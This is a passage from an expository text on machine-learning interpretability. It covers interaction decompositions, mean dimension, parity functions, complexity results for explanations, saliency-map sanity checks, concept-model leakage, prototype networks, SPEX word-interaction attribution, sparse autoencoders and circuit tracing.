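Bastian and Rabitz derive the same formula and observe that the variance is concentrated at low orders when c is below 1. The table shows this for 100 inputs.

| c | Share up to pairs | Share up to triples | Average order | Highest order needed for 90% | Number of terms up to that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 2 | 5,051 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 97% | 1.6 | 3 | 166,751 |
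| 0.25 | 6% | 15% | 5.9 | 9 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 0.000007% | 0.00006% | 20 | 25 | 4 × 10²³ |

At c = 0.5, the observation is right in the sense that the average order of 20 is low compared with 100, but no one could compute or read all the terms up to that order. A value of c below 1 guarantees only that the average order is below about half the number of inputs. A handful of orders is enough only if c is no larger than roughly 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. A plot in Bastian and Rabitz's own appendix shows that the order needed to capture 90 percent of the variance depends on both c and n, so the rule about c = 1 is best read as a loose summary.

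Monthly growth factors that vary by 5 percent are well within the limit, but inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 are not, because their c is 0.58. A standard test function multiplies the factors |4xᵢ − 2|, which have the same c when the xᵢ are spread evenly over that range. Kucherenko and colleagues classified this function in 2011 as dominated by high-order interactions, according to the Virtual Library of Simulation Experiments' *Roos & Arnold (1963) Function*.

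### The same product on a logarithmic scale

As with the product of two inputs in the pneumonia section, taking the logarithm leaves only main effects, provided that all the inputs are positive:

log f = log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ.

One hundred identical curves describe the logarithm completely, however large c is. They are easy to read, since a 1 percent rise in any input raises the output by 1 percent.

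The number of terms therefore measures how well a function can be written as a sum, not how complicated the function is. Multiplying the hundred numbers is a simple rule, but at c = 0.5 a sum needs more than 10²³ terms to capture most of it. The two-input formula 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is a small example, because it equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂). Bastian and Rabitz also consider the version with n inputs, which has 2ⁿ terms when written as a sum but is the product of only n brackets.

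Changing the output's scale has drawbacks. If an output is equally likely to be 1 or 100, its average is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10. A model that fits the logarithm well can also be far off in dollars for the largest cases. And many functions have no suitable scale. No transformation of the output turns x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ into a sum of one-input curves, because the increase in x₃ needed to offset a fall in x₁ depends on x₂ and x₄.

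### Finding the average order without the terms

An analyst can check whether a function is mostly low-order before trying to decompose it. An input's overall importance is the sum of all the shares that involve it. Adding these importances across all inputs counts each pair's share twice, each triple's three times, and so on, so the total is the average order of the terms, weighted by their shares of the variance. For the ozone formula the total is 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6, which matches the average calculated directly from the shares, with five sixths of the variance at order 1 and one sixth at order 2.

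Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, use this identity to estimate the average order, which they call the mean dimension, for models that are far too large to decompose. When the inputs are independent, the overall importance of input j is

½ × average of (f(x) − f(x with xⱼ redrawn))² / Var(f).

With 100 inputs and 1,000 random starting points, one version of the method needs 101,000 runs of the model. Hoyt and Owen applied the method to a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The ten scores that the network computes just before its final step had average orders between 1.35 and 2.0. Since every term has an order of at least 1, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most about 1 percent of the variance of any of these scores. The calculation treats the pixels as independent, although in real images they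 are not.

A function with many inputs can have a low or a high average order. Hoyt and Owen, in *Mean Dimension of Radial Basis Functions*, study functions that depend only on the distance between a case and a fixed centre. One family becomes almost perfectly additive as the number of inputs grows, while bell-shaped functions of the distance can have any average order from 1 to n.

Sharp thresholds tend to raise the order. *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) covers functions of a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs. If the output changes smoothly with the sum, the average order stays bounded however many inputs there are, but it may not if the output jumps.

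Suppose 101 people each vote yes or no independently, with equal probability. The number of yes votes is a sum, so its average order is 1. The result, whether the motion passes, has an average order of 8, because one person's vote matters only when the other 100 are evenly split. Main effects account for 64 percent of the variance of the result, and interactions among up to 101 votes account for the rest. A lender's score can therefore be much easier to decompose than its decisions to approve or refuse.

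### Are real systems mostly low-order?

Bastian and Rabitz's working assumption is that terms with at most three inputs are usually enough. The design of experiments has a similar assumption, called the sparsity-of-effects principle, that main effects and low-order interactions usually drive a response. A plausible reason is that a smooth function is nearly linear when its inputs vary little, just as the product is nearly additive when c is small.

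*Assessing Linearity in High Dimensions* (Owen, 2000) describes a portfolio of thirty-year mortgages whose value depends on 360 monthly changes in interest rates. These changes affect both what future payments are worth today and how many borrowers repay early, which stops their later payments. The formula looks strongly non-linear, yet some methods of averaging it worked far better than expected. Researchers found that this was because the function was almost a weighted sum of its 360 inputs.

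Owen then asked how anyone could detect this in a function with many more inputs. An ordinary linear regression with a million inputs needs at least a million cases, and he estimated that the calculation would take 760 years on his computer. His alternative estimates each coefficient separately, by multiplying the output by the standardised input and averaging over the cases. This works because the inputs are independent. In his test, which used only 100,000 evaluations, the true variance of the linear part was 1.0, but the estimate was 11.8 because summing the squares of a million noisy coefficients accumulates the noise. The size of this bias is predictable, and subtracting it gave 0.985. Dividing by the total variance of 1.08 gave a linear share of 91.1 percent, compared with a true share of 92.6 percent.

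The test function was artificial and built to be nearly linear, so the result shows that linearity can be measured but not that it is common. The result also doesn't show which inputs matter, because by a rough calculation the noise in each estimated coefficient was about three times as large as a typical coefficient. Owen's method can therefore show that a million curves would describe the function well, even when it can't estimate any one of them reliably.

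Ferrere and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary data. They decomposed three models that predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Each model has 81 inputs, so a full decomposition would have about 2.4 × 10²⁴ terms. Main effects alone recovered 86 percent of the variance in predictions for boosted trees, 88 percent for an explainable boosting machine and 89 percent for a neural network. Estimator error probably accounts for part of the remainder, as it did for the house prices.

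This supports the assumption, but the evidence is about fitted models, not nature. A learning method with limited data tends to find strong main effects first and may miss a complicated interaction, which makes the model look simpler than the material it describes. Correlation between inputs also increases the share of low-order terms. In the two-input formula, a correlation of 0.5 reduced the interaction's share from a third to a tenth even though the function stayed the same, and a table with 81 inputs probably contains many correlated ones.

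### Parity

One exception is the rule from the heart-disease section that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are "yes", which an explainable boosting machine can't represent. A rule like this is called a *parity function*, and it can have any number of inputs.

If we code yes as −1 and no as 1, parity is the product of the inputs. When both answers are equally likely, each input has a mean of zero and c is infinite. The single term that involves all n inputs then accounts for all the variance. With 100 inputs, an analyst who kept every term up to order 99 would have about 10³⁰ terms, all equal to zero.

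The decomposition of parity has only one term that varies, but an analyst who starts with main effects and works upwards gets no hint of which inputs that term involves. Someone who already suspects a parity rule can find which of 100 inputs it uses by solving a system of equations, with little more than 100 error-free examples. A method designed to find low-order functions can therefore miss a function that is simple in another way.

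Even the parity function can look low-order in some populations. Suppose three alarms each go off independently on 5 percent of days, and the output records whether an odd number went off. Usually at most one goes off, so the output is nearly always the same as whether any alarm went off, and main effects account for 80 percent of the variance.

Engineers use parity in error-checking codes, where a change to any single digit must be detectable. Natural examples are harder to think of. But a familiar set of rules, those of poker, can come close, since main effects explained 0.3 percent of the variance in the poker data.

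### Kolmogorov's theorem

In 1957, Andrey Kolmogorov proved a result that seems to make interactions unnecessary. Every continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1 can be written exactly as

f(x) = Σᵢ φᵢ(ψᵢ₁(x₁) + ψᵢ₂(x₂) + … + ψᵢₙ(xₙ)),

where i runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and every φ and ψ is a continuous function of one variable. For 100 inputs, this takes 201 outer functions and 20,100 inner ones. Some products have a simple representation of this kind. For example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which uses nothing but sums, differences and squares.

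Bastian and Rabitz say that the theorem turns the working assumption about high-dimensional systems into a mathematical fact, but this is true only of the number of functions required. They also note that these functions are highly non-smooth, which limits their use for approximation. Their non-smoothness also makes them useless to a reader.

A simpler construction shows the problem. Take x₁ = 0.123 and x₂ = 0.456 and interleave their digits to get 0.142536. This one number contains both inputs, so a function of it alone can reproduce any function of x₁ and x₂. But its graph would be very jagged, because neighboring numbers on its axis can come from quite different pairs of inputs. Kolmogorov's much more refined construction keeps every function continuous, but it also encodes the inputs together and leaves the outer functions to decode them. The inner functions can even be the same for every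 f, so plotting them gives no information about a particular f.

The theorem applies equally to systems that aren't easy to explain, so it doesn't show that most systems are. Unlike a curve in Kolmogorov's formula, a curve in an additive model shows the effect of one input, which makes it useful.

### Too little data

Even if a function has only low-order terms, an analyst needs enough data to estimate them. If we describe each input's effect with five polynomials, the 81 inputs of the superconductor data require 406 coefficients for the main effects and a constant. Adding all pairs raises this to 81,406, and adding triples raises it to about 10.7 million. The data set has 21,263 materials, so main effects are easy to estimate, but estimating pairs requires a further assumption, such as that most pair terms are zero.

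Without any assumption about order, the requirement is far greater. If all we know about a function of n inputs is a limit on its slopes, halving the guaranteed error of a standard grid method for numerical integration can take 2ⁿ times as many points. For 100 inputs, that is a factor of about 10³⁰.

Bastian and Rabitz tested how well boosted trees learn a product of ten inputs from 10,000 cases. The average squared error was 0.12 at c = 0.25, 0.39 at c = 0.5 and 10.1 at c = 1, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1. The first two results fit the theory, since main effects account for 75 percent of the variance at c = 0.25 but only 30 percent at c = 0.5. The third is hard to interpret because the product's standard deviation at c = 1 is 32 times its mean, so a few extreme cases can dominate the error, which varied greatly across the 50 runs.

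### Too much computation

An analyst who has the finished model can study it without more data, but some questions about it may take too long to answer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to explain single decisions by three kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows at most as a power of the model's size. For the other entries, no method is fast in every case if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

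| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| If only some inputs are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

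The answer to the question about the smallest change is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the loan applicant that lower balances would have led to approval. The smallest set of inputs that guaranteed that refusal was "high card balances". In a linear model, we can find such a set by fixing the inputs that count most for the decision, one at a time, until the rest can't reverse it. We can't rank a tree's inputs this way because an input's effect depends on the branch, so finding the smallest set can mean trying a huge number of combinations. Counting is easier in a tree, where we can add up the cases at each leaf, than in a linear model, where we have to find out how many combinations of weights exceed a threshold.

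By this standard, neural networks are never easier to explain than decision trees or linear models, and they are usually harder. Neither trees nor linear models are easier for every kind of explanation. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines decision trees, rule sets and rule lists more closely, and finds that even for these models some explanations take too much computation to be practical, while others can be computed quickly under the right conditions.

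Some explanations of additive models are also hard to compute. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that when each input has a short list of possible values and the inputs are independent, Shapley attributions are fast to compute for an additive score but #P-complete for a yes-or-no decision based on that score. An input's attribution for the score is its curve's value minus that curve's average, whereas its attribution for the decision depends on how often the other inputs leave the total close enough to the threshold for this input to change the decision. Explaining a refusal instead of a score, as the loan example recommended, can therefore require much more computation. The calculation is manageable if the points are small whole numbers, because there are few possible totals.

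Bassan and colleagues also found that it can be hard to determine whether an input ever affects the decision. For the invented lender, checking eight combinations of inputs was enough to show that the length of the credit history never did. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations.

These are worst-case results, and programs often solve particular hard problems of moderate size quickly. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision of a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but a set of 4,000 inputs is no use to an applicant.

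### Too much to read

The pneumonia model had 56 plots. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues built a much larger additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it on the records of 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 patients from 2013. The model used 3,956 inputs for each patient, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and earlier stays. The final model has 4,456 terms.

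Neither a lack of data nor computing time prevented this. Training took two to three days on ten computers. Truncation clearly worked, since the model includes only a few hundred of the 7.8 million possible pairs and no larger interactions, yet its AUC was 0.783, the same as for boosted trees and higher than the random forest's 0.767 and logistic regression's 0.752.

The model is a glass box by the definition used here, because its plots describe it completely. But at one minute per plot, reading them would take 74 hours, and the reader would still have to remember which of them affect each other. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't carefully examine all the terms of such a model. For each of three patients, they show the six terms that add most to the predicted risk, rather than the whole model. They report that often fewer than 100 terms are relevant to a patient.

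Both patients have a predicted risk of 93 percent, and a doctor would find the six terms listed for each informative. For the first patient, four terms count hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The other two are for large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. The second patient's six terms are all for drugs used in or alongside chemotherapy.

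They are also far from complete. The first patient's score is about 4.9 points above the score that corresponds to the average risk of 8.9 percent, and the six terms supply only 1.5 of those points. The smallest of the six adds 0.19, and no term outside the list can add more than that, so the rest would take at least nearly 20 more terms. Grouping related terms helps a little. The four counts of hospital stays overlap, since a stay in the past three months is also in the other three counts, so it makes sense to report them as one reason worth 1.1 points.

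Sorting the terms by patient is a good way to explain a prediction, but a poor way to check the model before use. The pneumonia researchers worried about unnoticed patterns like the asthma rule. In a model with 4,456 terms, such a pattern could sit in a plot that no one opens until it appears near the top of some patient's list. A term that wrongly *lowers* the risk would never appear in a list of what raises it most. For every term that involves a serious illness, whatever its average importance, a hospital could ask experts which direction they expect the effect to take before they see the plot. A computer could then pick out the plots that disagree, leaving the experts far fewer than 4,456 to read.

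## Images and long texts: thousands of inputs with no fixed meaning

The hospital readmission model had 3,956 inputs, but each had a name, and a doctor could say in advance what a high value ought to mean. Pixels have no such fixed meaning. In photographs 224 pixels wide and 224 high, pixel 5,012, the 84th in row 23, may show sky in one photograph and a beak in the next, so a partial dependence curve for its brightness would average over skies and beaks. Even a slight movement of the camera shifts the same bird's beak to other pixels. The twelfth word of a film review has no fixed meaning either.

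An analyst can still compute importance for a single photograph or text, as a map of the parts that matter to that prediction, but a curve for each input is no longer useful. To describe dependence, the analyst has to alter that photograph or text and see how the prediction changes, or find new variables that keep their meaning from one case to the next.

### Gradient maps

The oldest kind of importance map is the gradient,

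E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where S is the network's score for a class such as "junco". It shows how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, and a computer can find it for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

A gradient can be zero for a part of the image that matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how clearly two markings are visible, and S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), so that either marking is enough. When both are fully visible (x₁ = x₂ = 1), a small change to either leaves S at 1, and both gradients are zero. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image:

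E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

Starting from x̄ = 0, the score rises along the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each marking gets 0.5. These values add up to the change in the score, as Shapley attributions do. But with a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for every black pixel, so a black beak gets no importance however much the network relies on it.

Other methods are designed to produce maps that are easier to read. Grad-CAM computes gradients for a late layer of the network and gives a coarse map of regions. Guided BackProp discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which gives sharp outlines.

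### The randomisation tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produces pictures that look much like some of these maps.

1. Replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the maps before and after.
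2. Shuffle the labels of the training images, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided BackProp failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, and the maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a junco remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the map's pixel values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, a change that could not be seen from the map's brightness alone.

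Later work weakened the case against Guided BackProp, starting with Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). They pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and the correct maps may look alike. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks had to differ. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

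Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the scoring. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more after randomisation, and pure noise scores best because two noisy maps are never alike. A noisy method can therefore outscore an informative one. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, it cannot affect the network's output, whatever the upper weights are. A faithful map should then stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important, Guided BackProp predicted the effect on the network's output substantially better than plain or integrated gradients.

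Despite these criticisms, a map must still depend on the network, since one that is the same for every network can't explain any of them. But passing the tests is weak evidence that a map explains its network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to integrated gradients as well as SHAP.

### Removing part of a picture

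Blurring regions is one version of the deletion test, which removes parts of an image in order of importance and records how fast the network's confidence falls. The result depends on what replaces the missing parts. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested several kinds of map on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced the missing parts with black patches, the network's confidence during deletion averaged 0.346 for the best method and 0.355 for random order, so the maps seemed almost worthless. When they instead made the network ignore the missing parts, the average was 0.336 for the best methods and 0.512 for random order.

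A scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares probably confused the network wherever they were, hiding the differences between good and bad maps. The network was right for only 57 percent of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks, but the problem with the test should still apply to them.

Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, yet their scores differed widely, so a doctor can't judge a map by whether it highlights the right place. Even a perfect map shows only which part of the image the network uses. If it highlights a bird's head, the reader still doesn't know whether the colour, the shape or the background behind it mattered.

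### Named concepts

*Concept bottleneck models* replace pixels with variables that people already understand. One part of the network, g, estimates concepts such as "black wings" from the image, and a second part, h, predicts the species from those concepts alone:

image → g → concepts → h → species.

If the model computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the concepts, a reader can see which concepts matter and how. A user can also correct a wrong concept value and see how the prediction changes. The original study, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks in grading osteoarthritis from knee X-rays and identifying birds.

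CUB, the standard bird dataset, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how annotators recorded 312 attributes for each photograph, but most studies use a version with 112 attributes, decided by majority vote for each species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same attribute labels, even if a branch hides the wings. A network that recognises the species from other clues can then fill in all 112 attributes without detecting any of them.

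Estimates of concepts can also carry information beyond the concepts themselves. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one network to estimate two concepts from images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second to decide from these estimates whether a digit was odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The second network was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

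This happens because the estimates are probabilities. A 9 looks somewhat like a 4, so its probability of being a 4 might be 0.05, while a 0 gets 0.001. Both round to "not a 4", but the second network can use the difference to tell the digits apart. Researchers call this *leakage*. It directly affects importance, because the second network relies on "is a 4" even though no digit is a 4. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no prevents this, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can still encode a lot about the image.

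Leakage increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the answer was yes when at least two of three independent conditions held, but the researchers named only two of them as concepts. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. A concept model trained on the whole task at once reached 0.999, because its estimates of the two concepts also carried information about the third condition.

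*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that must classify reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless it gets information about scales some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a leaky model can still respond properly to a user's corrections if its training includes cases in which all the concepts have been corrected. He also notes that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions in terms of an incomplete list of concepts.

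This defends leaky models well as tools, but less well as explanations. A non-leaky model with missing concepts makes more mistakes, but its concept weights fully describe how it gets from concepts to species. In a leaky model, the weight for "black wings" also applies to any other information encoded in the "black wings" score.

A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its predictions. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero on two measures of leakage, far below three others. That design predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry extra information, but they also don't explain the prediction.

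### Prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a different design, ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a new photograph with stored parts of training photographs. For each species, it learns several typical patches, measures how closely any region of the new image resembles each patch, and adds up the weighted similarities. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the network identifies a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and wing bars resemble stored ones from that species.

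Prototype networks lose little accuracy by being readable. According to *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021), the original design correctly identified 81.1 percent of the CUB birds in uncropped photographs. A later version reached 86.4 percent, almost the same as the 86.5 percent of a network that highlights parts but has no prototypes. On photographs of dogs, the accuracy of prototype networks rose from 77.3 to 86.5 percent.

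Saying that a patch "resembles" a prototype is a weak explanation because the network measures similarity between its own internal descriptions of the patches. The researchers found prototypes that matched image parts with a different meaning. A reader can see that the network matched two wings, but not whether it did so because of the stripes, the colour or the angle of the light. KernelICL, which bases predictions on similar patients, has the same limitation.

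### Blanking out words

Texts are easier to break into meaningful parts than photographs, because most words mean something by themselves. But words interact strongly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" both sound negative but together express praise.

Their method replaces some words with blanks and records the model's score for each version. The table shows invented scores for four versions. A positive score means a favourable review.

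| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 4 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | −2 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | −2 |
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 0 |

Let a be 1 if "never" is present and −1 if it is blank, and let b be the same for "fails". The *Fourier transform* expresses the score as a weighted sum of products of these signs. Each product's coefficient is the average of the four scores, each multiplied by the product's value for that input.

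1. The constant is (4 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0.
2. For a, the signs are +, +, − and −, which gives (4 − 2 + 2 − 0)/4 = 1. By symmetry, the coefficient of b is also 1.
3. For the product ab, the signs are +, −, − and +, which gives (4 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.

The score is therefore a + b + 2ab. A method that reports only single words would give "never" and "fails" one positive point each, as if each word expressed praise. The joint term shows that the two words matter mainly as a pair.

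This is the functional ANOVA decomposition again, applied to a population of altered sentences in which each word is present or blank with equal probability, independently of the others. The squares of the coefficients are the variances of the terms, so the pair accounts for 4/6 of the variance and each single word for 1/6. In general, for a text with n words,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (product of the signs of the words in T) × score,

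where the sum covers all 2ⁿ versions and T is any group of words.

### Finding a few terms among 2ⁿ

A 1,000-word review has too many possible combinations of blanked-out words to score them all. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are far from zero, and it chooses which words to blank out in order to find those few.

1. Choose a set of versions for which the coefficients fall into 256 groups, so that the scores reveal only the total of each group. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
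2. Switch a chosen set of words in every version, blanking those that were present and restoring those that were blank. A coefficient changes sign if its term contains an odd number of the switched words.
3. Repeat with other sets of words. The sequence of sign changes identifies the words in the term, and the sets follow an error-correcting code, so a few misleading signs do no harm.
4. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave other groups with a single large coefficient, and continue.

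For a text of 1,000 words, switching words one at a time would take about 1,000 rounds, but the code needs 56. SPEX uses three groupings, so it calls the model 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 times. A text of 12 to 36 words takes 21,504 calls.

Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as R², the share of the variance in the model's scores that the recovered terms account for. They computed it on 10,000 new versions of the input with random parts blanked out.

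| Task | Inputs | Average number of terms | R², SPEX | R², best method without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

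Interactions help, but more than a third of the variance remains unexplained for the question-answering tasks. The method also finds fewer terms as the texts get longer. Longer reviews are unlikely to be simpler, so it probably misses more of their weak terms.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of calls about tenfold. They noticed that large interactions usually come with large terms for smaller groups of the same words. When they dropped one word from an important group, the remaining words also formed an important group more than 80 percent of the time. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX scores a random set of versions, fits boosted trees to the scores, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fidelity of the full set. For 100 inputs, the tests used between 1,300 and 5,300 calls.

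The house-price model that nobody could read is thus used here to explain a larger model. Like low-order methods in general, it fails when the output depends, for example, on five words jointly but on no smaller group of them, as with a parity function, because the trees have no smaller effect to build on. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports the assumption that only a few terms are needed. The top 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's outputs on all masked versions of its prompts. But a prompt with n maskable parts has 2ⁿ masked versions, and the test needs all of them, so it is practical only when n is small.

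### A trolley that threatens nobody

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They told the model that a runaway trolley was heading *away* from five people and that pulling a lever might strain a muscle. They then asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true, and the model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time.

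SHAP attributed the wrong answer to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five lives. This is plausible because the four words recall that version, but the interaction shows only which words led to the wrong answer.

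A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX attributed a harmful effect to many words in the sentence about the strain, although that sentence is a reason *not* to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. This test is more convincing than the interaction alone because it checks the explanation on a text that someone might really write.

### What a blank does to the meaning

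Most of the versions that SPEX scores read as gibberish because about half their words are missing. A 300-word review with random blanks keeps about 150 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the full review is 17 standard deviations from that average. A high R² therefore shows that the terms describe how the model responds to texts with half their words missing, but they could still be wrong about the text that the user wants explained. Butler and colleagues provide some reassurance by starting from the complete text and removing the inputs that each method ranks as most influential. Removing those chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen without accounting for interactions.

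*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that replacing a word with a blank cleanly removes its meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. But in the paper's own example, "He is a green hand", the phrase "green hand" means a beginner, so blanking "green" also changes the meaning of "hand". Blanks are also familiar only to models trained to fill in gaps. Most current language models were trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, so a blank is unfamiliar input for them.

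Filling the gaps with likely words would make the texts realistic, but it would often restore what the analyst wanted to remove. This is the same choice between marginal and conditional averaging, made harder because a single word can reverse the meaning of a page. Using whole sentences as inputs reduces the problem, because a text often still makes sense with a sentence missing. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

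### Variables inside the network

Some researchers look for better variables inside the model. An attention head is a component that moves information from one word to another, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Butler and colleagues, who developed a method called ProxySPEX, treated 96 heads from three layers as the inputs and the model's accuracy on history questions as the output. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times. When they kept only the best heads, accounting for interactions between heads in the selection preserved more accuracy than ranking them one by one. But *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found important heads for mathematics without modelling interactions. It searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations, while ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations on 96 heads. Switching off its top five heads lowered accuracy about as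 much as switching off those chosen by ProxySPEX.

A head can do unrelated jobs in different texts, so knowing that it matters doesn't show what it contributes. *Sparse autoencoders* look for variables with a single meaning. They rewrite the network's activity h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one input. People or another language model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

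The names are the least reliable part of this method. Even for tables, where a name can be an exact rule, some of the rules that Elhadri and colleagues found covered less than a third of the cases that strongly activated the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the 2018 randomisation test to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights, and an automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. So a convincing name for a feature doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple linear classifiers detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

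### Tracing circuits

Features are more useful if we know how they affect each other. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with a dictionary of features and graphed which features activated which others as the model produced an answer. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which then promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because replacing features it did not use would not have changed the answer so precisely.

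The coverage is much more modest. A version of an 18-layer research model built from features predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two agree exactly, but these terms are unexplained. The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads draw information from some words rather than others. Even with these allowances, the team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

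Researchers are also getting better at locating the parts that matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored 5.6 on the hidden test set of a benchmark for this task, and the next best method scored 1.95. The scores are for comparing methods and are not percentages of behaviour explained.

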